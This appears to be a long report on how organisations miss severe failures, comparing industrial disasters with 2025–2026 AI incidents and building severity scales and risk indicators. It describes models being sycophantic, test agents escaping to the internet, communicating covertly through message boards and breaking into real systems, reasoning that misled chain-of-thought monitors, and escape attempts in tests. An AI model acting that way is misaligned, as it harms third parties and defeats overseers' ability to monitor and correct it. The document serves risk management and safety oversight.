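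In Vaughan's account, the people closest to the seals believed that the risk was acceptable, and managers did not knowingly go ahead with a launch that was too dangerous. Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". Anyone who works with a system every day could come to see its problems as normal, including the people who review an AI company's flagged transcripts.

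We can separate a failure of reporting from a failure of judgment by asking whether a complete and honest report would have told the decision makers something new. It would have told BP's board committee something new, because the rising leak figures were missing from the committee's annual reports. BP's executives are a mixed case, since they knew about serious problems at Texas City but gave the injury rates too much weight. At JPMorgan, managers already knew about the breaches and the risk manager had the loss projection, so the failure there was one of judgment or honesty. Vaughan's theory fits JPMorgan poorly if people deliberately hid losses, because someone who hides a loss presumably knows that others would not accept it.

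Columbia involved both kinds of failure. The slide obscured the most important comparison, and managers had for years seen shuttles return safely after foam strikes, which made a strike seem tolerable. Vaughan's publisher describes the decisions before Columbia's loss as similar to those before Challenger's. At Davis-Besse, the 1993 conclusion about leaks looks mainly like a failure of judgment, made worse by an assessment that left out available information.

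Fixed thresholds offer some protection against normalization because they preserve the original standard, but only if people resist changing them after each breach. Google's alert thresholds for AI capabilities, which staff may update after a model reaches one, could drift as NASA's limits for the seals did. A dashboard that shows the original threshold next to the current one would make the drift visible, though people might still not object to it.

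### How much clearer the warnings look afterwards

Investigators know which warning came before the disaster, but people at the time had to pick it out from many others. The Baker Panel admitted that it read BP's reports with "20/20 hindsight". It also acknowledged that BP's managers tried year after year to fix safety problems, though with little near-term effect on process safety.

The Texas City refinery's safety plan of March 15, 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". This was little more than a prediction of the refinery's usual death rate, because 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one about every 16 months. An email from that February is better evidence of foresight, because in it the site's safety manager expressed a fear that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger".

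JPMorgan's $6.3 billion projection was an estimate of what the bank could lose, not a forecast of what it would lose, so its closeness to the actual loss of $6.2 billion is also less remarkable than it seems. The projection might have been just as reasonable if the bank had lost $1 billion, though few people would remember it. The manager who called it garbage may have had reason to doubt the exact figure, even if dismissing the whole estimate was a mistake.

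Similar warnings also existed in places where no disaster followed. The Baker Panel found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries. Toledo, a small refinery, had 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as any of the three refineries the panel compared it with. An executive who studied every refinery's figures could have worried about several of them, but only Texas City exploded. Companies across the industry commonly relied on injury rates, so nobody could have used that practice alone to predict which plant was about to have an accident.

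Suppose that one plant in 100 has a major accident each year, and that serious warnings are on record at 80% of the plants about to have one and at 20% of the rest. Among 10,000 plants, 80 have warnings and then an accident, while 1,980 have warnings and no accident. A plant with warnings therefore has about a 4% chance of an accident that year. An investigator who sees the warnings after an accident may feel that it was obviously coming. But if an executive had closed every plant with warnings beforehand, about 96% of them would not have had an accident that year even if they had stayed open.

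A 4% chance of an explosion that could kill 15 people is still four times the average, and it would justify an urgent inspection even if the executive could not predict the accident. Warnings to a board should therefore come with some measure of how often they turn out to matter. Without it, directors may dismiss every warning after a few false alarms, or demand a shutdown each time.

Some of the findings also depend little on hindsight. Before the explosion, BP had acknowledged that injury rates were a weak indicator, and its staff had told the board committee that they would monitor leaks. The leak figures for 2003 were available while Texas City was still operating normally. It is uncertain whether the committee would have understood them, but anyone in 2004 who compared its reports with BP's plans could have noticed that the figures were missing.

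## What AI developers' incident reports show

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of failures that their own checks missed. These accounts are weaker evidence than the inquiries into BP or Columbia, because the companies mostly investigated themselves and disclosed little about what their executives and boards read at the time. But they include enough dates, counts and frank admissions to distinguish four reasons why a severe failure might not affect a decision.

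| Reason | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|
| No indicator existed | No regular figure counts this kind of event, and the company may not even have logged it |
| The indicator averaged the failure away | A figure includes the event but barely moves |
| Someone saw the signal and did not pass it on | An alert, ticket or message stops below the decision makers |
| Decision makers received the signal and gave other evidence more weight | The warning is in the material for the decision |

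A company needs to know which of these happened before it changes anything. A better chart might fix the averaging, but it wouldn't help when an engineer looks at an alert and closes it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, staff saw that something was wrong, and the next day they began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

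Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it, generally gave favourable results, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

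The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether this vague unease justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

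The decision makers therefore knew about the testers' unease but gave more weight to other evidence. The unease was probably a weak signal because there was no sycophancy score. With a poor score, the testers could have identified and quantified what was bothering them.

The A/B test also overlapped with the model's training, a flaw that is easy to miss on a dashboard. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to win approval would be likely to do well on it. OpenAI believes the new reward helped weaken the one that had kept sycophancy in check, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

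The decision may have been reasonable. If testers had often felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, their unease was poor evidence, but OpenAI did not report how often this had happened. The sycophancy affected the model's general manner and staff noticed it within days, so it was not in itself a tail failure. The tail failure would be an occasional conversation in which the model encouraged someone in a crisis to do something dangerous. An A/B test that measures whether users liked the model on average could not have detected such conversations, however many users took part.

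OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early testing phase for volunteers, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. This last change matters most because it lets testers' concerns stop a launch, and testers could notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure, whereas sycophancy tests detect only sycophancy. However, OpenAI did not define how much concern is enough, so the rule still depends on someone being willing to delay a popular product because of testers' impressions.

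### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. But OpenAI's August technical report describes three earlier occasions when staff or monitoring tools had detected related behaviour.

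In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents that should have been working separately were exchanging information through it. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and found the agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

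On July 5, after an outage, a second alert led responders to find that agents had seriously compromised an internal service. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that point. Yet responders had connected the activity to a message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May.

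In this case, people mostly saw warning signs and did not pass them on, but the July 5 alert shows that a warning can also be passed on without its most important part. Staff responded quickly to what looked like a security fault in a piece of software. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but by July 8 the agents had made another. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating without permission since May, they might have asked whether it was safe to restart the tests at all, though it is not certain that they would have waited.

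The June 27 judgment is easier to understand from the on-call responders' position. The test measured how well agents could attack software, so some strange network activity was probably normal, and the responders may not have known about the observations in May. Each event had a fairly innocent explanation, but together they showed that agents had been communicating and getting around restrictions for more than a month. OpenAI does not seem to have had a place where anyone would see the events together. A monthly count of incidents would not have helped much, because it would have shown three events but not that they were connected.

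OpenAI's technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have" and admits that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

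OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. A dashboard built from their output could have been accurate and reassuring while containing nothing about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the staff who investigated one let the run continue. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on escalation and who can stop a run.

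### What Anthropic found when it searched its records

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents, and by the next day it had found three. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two victims that Anthropic was able to reach. The earliest of the six runs dated from April.

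Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why routine checks had little chance of finding them. The company had built up its monitoring of internal coding agents, but that work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not give the sample size. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Even then, a reviewer would have had to recognise what had happened.

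In September, Anthropic reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing records for METR to review. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

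The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is good evidence that it worked, though four is a small number and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. However, when Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the incidents, those that read a model's chain of thought missed the one that worried the company most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning misled the monitors. An AI system that searches old transcripts could make the same mistake.

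The two searches also show how much a failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. That makes the failure look nearly 3,000 times as rare as in the first search, although the events are almost the same. Anthropic searched widely on purpose, which makes sense when looking for incidents. But most of those transcripts probably came from situations in which Claude could not have attacked anyone, so they would be a poor denominator for a board that wants to know how risky cybersecurity tests are.

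Anthropic also changed its mind about the kind of failure involved. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude's written reasoning described the internet as part of the simulation. By September, after experiments on the transcripts, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its earlier claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. A dashboard that staff filled in on July 30 would have omitted one incident and listed a cause that was at best half right.

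Tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour and described them in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. But it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed clues about whether the target was real.

Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn, because a task that rewards cheating can teach a model to misbehave more widely. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The reviewers were under pressure because, by the spring of 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month in April, it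 flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

The plainest example of a missing indicator involves contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to Claude through a setting that turned off the blocking of dangerous requests. The setting also turned off logging, so flagged messages were neither recorded nor sent to a reviewer. Any count of these contractors' flagged messages would have been zero, whatever the messages contained. Anthropic could check what the contractors had asked only by going back to the raw transcripts.

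### Tens of thousands of incidents

The searches soon produced too many events to describe one by one. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources. It includes successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around safeguards, both in the real world and in internal tests. In some of those tests, staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents so far are not known to have caused real harm.

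Mills does not say how many records were searched, so readers cannot convert the total into a rate. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate can produce many incidents. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, though the test was designed so that the model could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

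Unlike an average, a total like this sounds alarming, but a director who reads "tens of thousands" still does not know whether three of them or 3,000 were severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) handles this better by grouping a set of lesser cases into four types, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. It also states that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Readers can then take them seriously without counting them together with the break-ins.

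How a company classifies an event can also determine who hears about it. The Hugging Face break-in counted as a security incident, so it went through the usual response process, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement a day after linking them to the break-in. OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as another message board, but that activity did not go through the same process. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI regarded it as a kind of misalignment it had already documented.

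Outside researchers noticed that activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. They inferred that employees had probably discovered the activity and shut the agents down, according to Fortune (2026). If they are right, someone at OpenAI considered the activity serious enough to stop, but that would not show whether senior leaders knew. The independent review of the Hugging Face incident could not settle such questions, because OpenAI set its terms and limited it to roughly the week of the break-in.

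OpenAI has since adopted a process with deadlines for publishing cases of misalignment, and it released six on September 16. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October. If both are correct, at least one incident went unnoticed for more than four months. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls to catch such incidents and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

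### A flat rate with rising severity

The best evidence about averaging comes from OpenAI's investigation of how its agents had learned to communicate without permission. The company used AI monitors to review the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about constant during the run, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

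OpenAI plotted the two rates on separate charts and had to enlarge the vertical scale for the serious cases, which were presumably a small part of the total. As in the invented two-month example, the serious cases could multiply without visibly changing the total.

OpenAI calculated both rates only after the incident, so its leaders had no flat line on a dashboard to mislead them during the run. If someone had added an indicator for unauthorised communication, the obvious choice would have been the total rate, which could have made the leaders more confident when they should have become less so.

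A total rate can sometimes reveal the problem. OpenAI also measured how often agents probed parts of their computer environment unrelated to the task. That rate rose during training, so a simple count would have revealed the increase. A total is useful when mild and serious cases rise together, but staff cannot know whether they do until they have counted them separately at least once.

It could also have helped to break results down by whether a task had ever been solved and by how long agents could reason. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An average over all tasks and settings would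 have mixed the agents most likely to misbehave with a much larger number that had little reason to.

None of the 2026 disclosures clearly shows decision makers watching an average that hid a severe failure. That may partly reflect how companies find incidents. An alert leaves a ticket, which an investigator looking for missed warnings will probably find. A rate that stayed flat attracts no attention unless someone goes back and sorts the underlying records by severity, and OpenAI did that only after a break-in prompted it to.

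## Choosing severity levels and risk indicators

OpenAI separated mild from serious cases of unauthorised communication only after the break-in. A dashboard can show that difference every month only if staff decide beforehand what counts as serious and which signs to measure. The steps are best taken in this order:

1. Write the severity scale before looking at any data.
2. Name the severe outcomes that the company most wants to prevent.
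3. Describe, step by step, how each one could happen.
4. Choose indicators for several of those steps.
5. Give each indicator a threshold, a data source and an owner, the person responsible for managing that risk.

Staff who look at the data first may be tempted to set the top level just above the worst event they have found. The invented company whose agent switched off the security logging might write this scale:

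| Level | Unauthorised action by an agent |
|---|---|
| S1 | Opens something the task did not call for, with no effect on security or data |
| S2 | Changes something outside its task that staff can fully undo within a day |
| S3 | Uses a password nobody gave it, weakens a safeguard or copies confidential data to the wrong place inside the company |
| S4 | Breaks into another organisation's systems, exposes customers' data or destroys something staff cannot restore |

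Reviewers give each event two severity levels, one for what happened and one for what would have happened if a single circumstance had been different. The password session is S3 for what happened and S4 for what would have happened, because an intruder could have used the gap to steal customers' data. Reviewers may change only one circumstance, since with enough bad luck almost any event could end in disaster. Two reviewers should also rate the same sample separately. Different trained people should get the same result from the same event under CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), which was written for the chemical industry.

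*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method for the third step from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields work forward from a first fault to its consequences and backward from an accident to its possible causes. In the password case, a job stalls, the agent finds a password in a file, logs in and switches off the logging, and an intruder gets in before anyone notices. The company could count passwords in files that agents can read, unauthorised log-ins, and the hours until staff notice a missing log. The password count would give a warning before any agent had misbehaved.

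A path to harm that nobody has thought of will have no indicator. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, therefore also want open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has identified yet.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

A KRI tracks the level of a risk, while a key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works. The SaferAI framework sets their thresholds in pairs, so that if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach its threshold too. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example based on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain a specified level of protection against model theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

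That 1% is the risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. At the same tolerance, a more capable model needs better safeguards, and if the developer cannot provide them, it has to stop development until it can. Few safeguards exist against the most severe risks, so in practice a developer may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

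Developers seem to be some way from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 6% for its KCIs. The company promised "rigorous security protocols" for any model that showed frontier-level capabilities before deployment, but did not define "rigorous". The company also scored each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards, but set no limit on the score after safeguards, although it could easily have done so.

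Most developers use capability thresholds as their key risk indicators. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly show that harm is possible and often omit external conditions, such as who might attack and how. American aviation, by contrast, allows at most one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. Developers also commonly judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's. The total risk can then keep rising even though each increase looks small, much as the accepted damage to Challenger's seals grew over time.

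An aviation-style threshold requires data that AI developers do not have. According to the SaferAI framework, current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. The pairs are still useful because they force a company to write down its assumptions where others can dispute them.

The same figure can sometimes serve as either a KRI or a KCI. A speaker in the Institute of Operational Risk's *Good and Bad Practices for Risk and Control Monitoring* argues that the two differ only in the source and use of the information. If a permission check blocks 300 attempts by agents one month and 450 the next, agents may be trying more often or the check may have improved. Staff can find out which by having test agents make a known number of attempts and counting how many the check blocks.

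### Leading and lagging indicators

The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) sorts refining industry events into four tiers of indicators, from early warnings to disasters. It is part of a wider effort to improve safety measurement that followed the Texas City inquiries. The right-hand column below adds rough equivalents for AI agents.

| Tier | What refineries count | Possible equivalent for agents |
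|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with the gravest consequences, such as a death, an official evacuation or $100,000 of fire damage | An agent breaks into another organisation's systems |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences, such as an injury that needs more than first aid | An agent uses a password it was not given |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, including near misses | A permission check blocks an agent |
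| 4 | Weaknesses in daily discipline and management | Staff leave passwords where agents can read them |

Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators. Tier 4 is the clearest leading indicator because it gives the earliest warning. The two categories overlap, and CCPS points out that a Tier 2 leak is also an early warning of a Tier 1 leak, since both mean that some layer of protection has failed. It recommends that companies choose indicators at every tier.

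API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 suitable for internal use. Tiers 3 and 4 depend too much on the individual site for companies to compare them. Outsiders can therefore compare only the figures that arrive latest.

Under API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), a refinery leak counts as Tier 1 if it has any one of the listed consequences, so a small leak and low repair costs cannot offset a death. Companies score each Tier 1 event in five categories, such as human health and fire damage, with up to 27 points in each. One worker's death scores 9 points and several deaths score 27, so an explosion that killed 15 workers would get the same health score as one that killed two. The maximum total for an event is 135 points, the same as 135 of the mildest Tier 1 events combined. An AI company that gives S4 events points will have the same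 problem unless it also describes each event separately.

### What the injury rate says about deaths

The four tiers are based on the assumption that small events come before large ones. If minor incidents become more frequent, a severe one may be imminent, according to AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*. A study of construction injuries suggests that whether this holds depends on which small events a company counts.

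*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the kind of injury rate that BP's executives relied on, the number of recordable injuries (roughly those needing more than first aid) per 200,000 hours of work. The study used monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations over 15 years. The paper gives a total of 3.26 trillion worker-hours, which is probably an error in the units, since it would take about 109 million full-time workers over that period. The sample was still clearly large.

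The researchers fitted statistical models to each organisation's past injury rates and tested how well the models predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so the paper attributes 96–98% of the variation to chance. This is a rough measure of chance, because a poor model would also miss real changes in safety. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data.

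The paper supports the general point with a simpler calculation, in which one company's injury rate is almost twice another's but the difference could easily be chance. The first company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and the second has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain each company's underlying rate, are 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, which overlap substantially.

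The study also found no association between changes in the injury rate and deaths. Hallowell and colleagues conclude that injuries and deaths follow different patterns and happen for different reasons. Deaths are so rare that even a large study could have missed a weak link, but these data give a board no grounds for treating a falling injury rate as evidence of fewer future deaths.

The two findings apply differently to AI. Small numbers are a problem only for S3 and S4 events. A developer with 20,000 minor failures a month can measure their rate precisely, because chance alone will seldom change the total by more than about 1.5%. The lack of a link with deaths is the greater concern, since a developer could know its rate of minor failures almost exactly and learn nothing from it about severe ones.

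This objection applies less to the refinery tiers because their events are more alike. A small leak and a large one can come from the same corroded pipe, whereas a cut finger and a fatal fall usually have little in common. For AI agents, an unauthorised log-in that did no harm is probably better evidence about future break-ins than a thousand wrongly opened folders. This is the reason for describing the path to a severe outcome before choosing what to count.

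The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that leading indicators do not predict the future, though they give managers a chance to act on problems as they develop.

### Counts, benchmarks, near misses and single events

A count of failures rises when a company has more users or monitors more of them, even if its systems are no more dangerous. Dividing by exposure corrects for this but can make growing harm look like progress. If severe failures go from 2 in 10 million sessions to 3 in 20 million, the rate falls by a quarter while the number of victims probably rises. For S3 and S4 events, decision makers need to see both the count and the exposure.

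An incident rate also depends on the measure of exposure used as its denominator. The American Petroleum Institute (API) divides the number of leaks by hours worked because companies already have that figure and it has some relevance to harm. It excludes hours from major construction projects, which could otherwise lower a refinery's leak rate without any reduction in leaks. An AI developer should similarly exclude sessions in which an agent has no tools and could not have done the harm in question.

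Benchmark scores are available before launch, when there are no real events to count, but they can be poor proxies for harm. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead decision makers. All 26 had significant weaknesses in at least one of five areas. Sixteen had no safeguard against defining a task more broadly than their questions covered.

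The ratings are partly subjective. Five reviewers who scored one benchmark separately agreed only moderately, and the highest-scoring benchmark shares an author with the study. The basic concern is still sound. For example, a test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests would not have caught the password session, because nobody in it asked for anything harmful.

A benchmark is a better key risk indicator (KRI) if experts first decide what a score would mean in the real world. The SaferAI framework suggests asking them which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Their answer is still an opinion, but it connects the test to a particular harm, and staff can compare it with real incidents after the model launches.

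Near misses provide more data about severe failures without anyone having to suffer one. CCPS recommends that companies base their response to a near miss on the potential harm as well as the actual harm. But a rise in reported near misses is hard to interpret. Danger may be growing or, particularly in a new reporting programme, staff may have become more willing to report. A target for fewer near misses is a bad idea because the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting them.

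A single event should cross a threshold if it could have caused S4 harm, since waiting for a trend would mean waiting for more such events. But an indicator that is red most of the time is not much use. If S4 events occur on average once every 20 million sessions, a company with 20 million sessions a month will have at least one S4 event in 63% of months. The indicator would be red for seven or eight months in a typical year, even if the rate of events had not changed. It is better to require someone senior to read the case and record a decision, and to set the indicator's status by a separate rule.

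### When staff manage the number

Once bonuses or launch dates depend on an indicator, people may improve the number without improving safety. Exponent (2023), a consultancy, lists underreporting and "case management" among the problems with the injury rate. Case management can mean treating or classifying an injury in a way that keeps it out of the statistics. Reviewers at an AI company could similarly rate a doubtful S4 event as S3, especially if an S4 rating would delay a launch.

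Some benchmarks use an AI model to grade the answers. A developer that obtains the grading model can run it inside its product and block any answer that the grader would mark as unsafe. McGregor and colleagues point out that the product would then get a perfect safety score. But it could still do harm in any way that the grader does not recognise.

A number can also improve for legitimate reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change in how events are classified. In 2021, API and CCPS moved outdoor leaks of strong acids and similar corrosive chemicals from Tier 1 to Tier 2 because they had tended to do less damage than those of toxic or flammable materials. CCPS acknowledges that the change may lower the number of reported events without reducing the amount of chemicals released.

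The best protection is probably to keep the people who benefit from a good number from producing it. The SaferAI framework makes a senior manager the owner of each risk and has a different executive, often called the chief risk officer, challenge that manager's decisions. An indicator could work the same way, with the owner responsible for reducing unauthorised actions and another team for rating them. Auditors can then rate a sample again without seeing the original levels. If they rate many events S4 that the first team rated S3, the board should hear about it.

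### A worked indicator for unauthorised actions

Suppose the invented company replaces its indicator, the rate of all unauthorised actions, with one that covers only serious unauthorised actions. All figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A session in which an agent does something that neither its task nor its written permissions allow, with potential severity S3 or S4 |
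| Exposure | All agent sessions, 2 million in March |
| Coverage | 60%, or 1.2 million monitored sessions |
| Data source | Command logs from the servers, not the agent's own account |
| Owner | The head of the agent platform, while the security team rates severity |
| KRI | Estimated number of serious actions per year at the current pace |
| KCI | Share of serious actions that staff detect and undo within an hour, measured with harmless test actions |
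| Risk tolerance | At most a 10% chance per year that agents cause actual S4 harm |
| Single-event threshold | Any event with potential severity S4 |
| Known blind spot | Harm that is visible only across several sessions |

Under the new rules, reviewers on duty read every flagged session within the hour instead of reading a random 50 each month. The 600 flags in March come to about 20 a day. Reviewers find 90 false alarms, 460 S1 events, 42 S2 events, 7 S3 events and the password session, which they rate S4 for the harm it could have caused. The company therefore has eight serious actions on record.

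The true number of serious actions is probably higher, because the monitor covers only 60% of sessions and, in tests, catches 80% of the serious actions in the sessions it covers. Eight detected actions therefore suggest about ten in the monitored sessions, 17 in all 2 million sessions and 200 a year. The KCI is 80% of 60%, or 48%, because staff can undo only what the monitor detects.

The company's experts estimate that one serious action in 500 leads to S4 harm if nobody undoes it within an hour, and that the others do no such harm. If *N* is the number of serious actions per year and *K* is the KCI, the expected number of S4 harms per year is:

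*N* × 0.002 × (1 − *K*)

With 200 actions and a KCI of 48%, the result is 0.21, which means about a 19% chance of at least one S4 harm in a year, almost twice the tolerance. To lower the chance to about 10%, the company must either raise the KCI to 75%, which it could do by monitoring 94% of sessions, or cut serious actions to about 96 a year, which it could do by removing passwords from files that agents can read.

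The company also uses the formula to set its paired thresholds. The KCI must be at least 50% at 100 serious actions a year, 75% at 200, and 90% at 500. If the company cannot meet the required level, it removes the agents' access to security settings until it can.

Basing the KRI on an estimate also keeps it from dropping just because monitoring coverage drops. If the company halved its monitoring to 30% of sessions, it would detect about four serious actions a month instead of eight, and a simple count would make it look as if serious actions had halved. The estimate would stay at about 200 a year, while the KCI would fall to 24%.

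The weakest figure is the experts' estimate of one in 500. If the true figure is one in 100, the yearly chance of S4 harm is about 65% and the KCI must reach 95%. With only eight events, the number of serious actions a year could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90 to 390, so the company should publish that range and use several months of data. The estimate could also be too low if the monitor did not cover the agents with the most access.

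The blind spot is harder to measure. This monitor reads one session at a time, so it could miss agents that cooperate through a message board, as OpenAI's agents did, if each message looks harmless alone. The test actions imitate failures staff already know about, so the monitor probably catches fewer than 80% of those they haven't anticipated.

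## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The invented company could estimate its serious unauthorised actions because it already had eight on record. Before a launch, a developer may have no recorded failures to work from. Suppose the larger developer from the two-month example runs 3,000 safety tests on a new model and sees no S4 failure. The launch committee's page will probably show a severe failure rate of 0%, which is correct for the tests, but the committee has to decide whether to release the model into 20 million sessions a month.

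### The rule of three

If every test has the same probability *p* of failing and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean result. To find it at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised the underlying bound in 1983.

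For 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound is 0.1%, which at 20 million sessions a month allows 20,000 S4 failures. The true number could be zero, but if the rate were 0.1% or higher, 3,000 tests would produce no failures at most 5% of the time. If there is one failure in the tests, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3.

Month B's six S4 failures amount to one in 3.3 million sessions, a rate far below this bound, so 3,000 tests would have about a 0.09% chance of catching at least one. The tests would also barely distinguish the two months, although month B had six times as many severe failures. The chance of seeing no failures is 99.985% at month A's rate and 99.91% at month B's. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at month B's rate, the developer would need 10 million tests.

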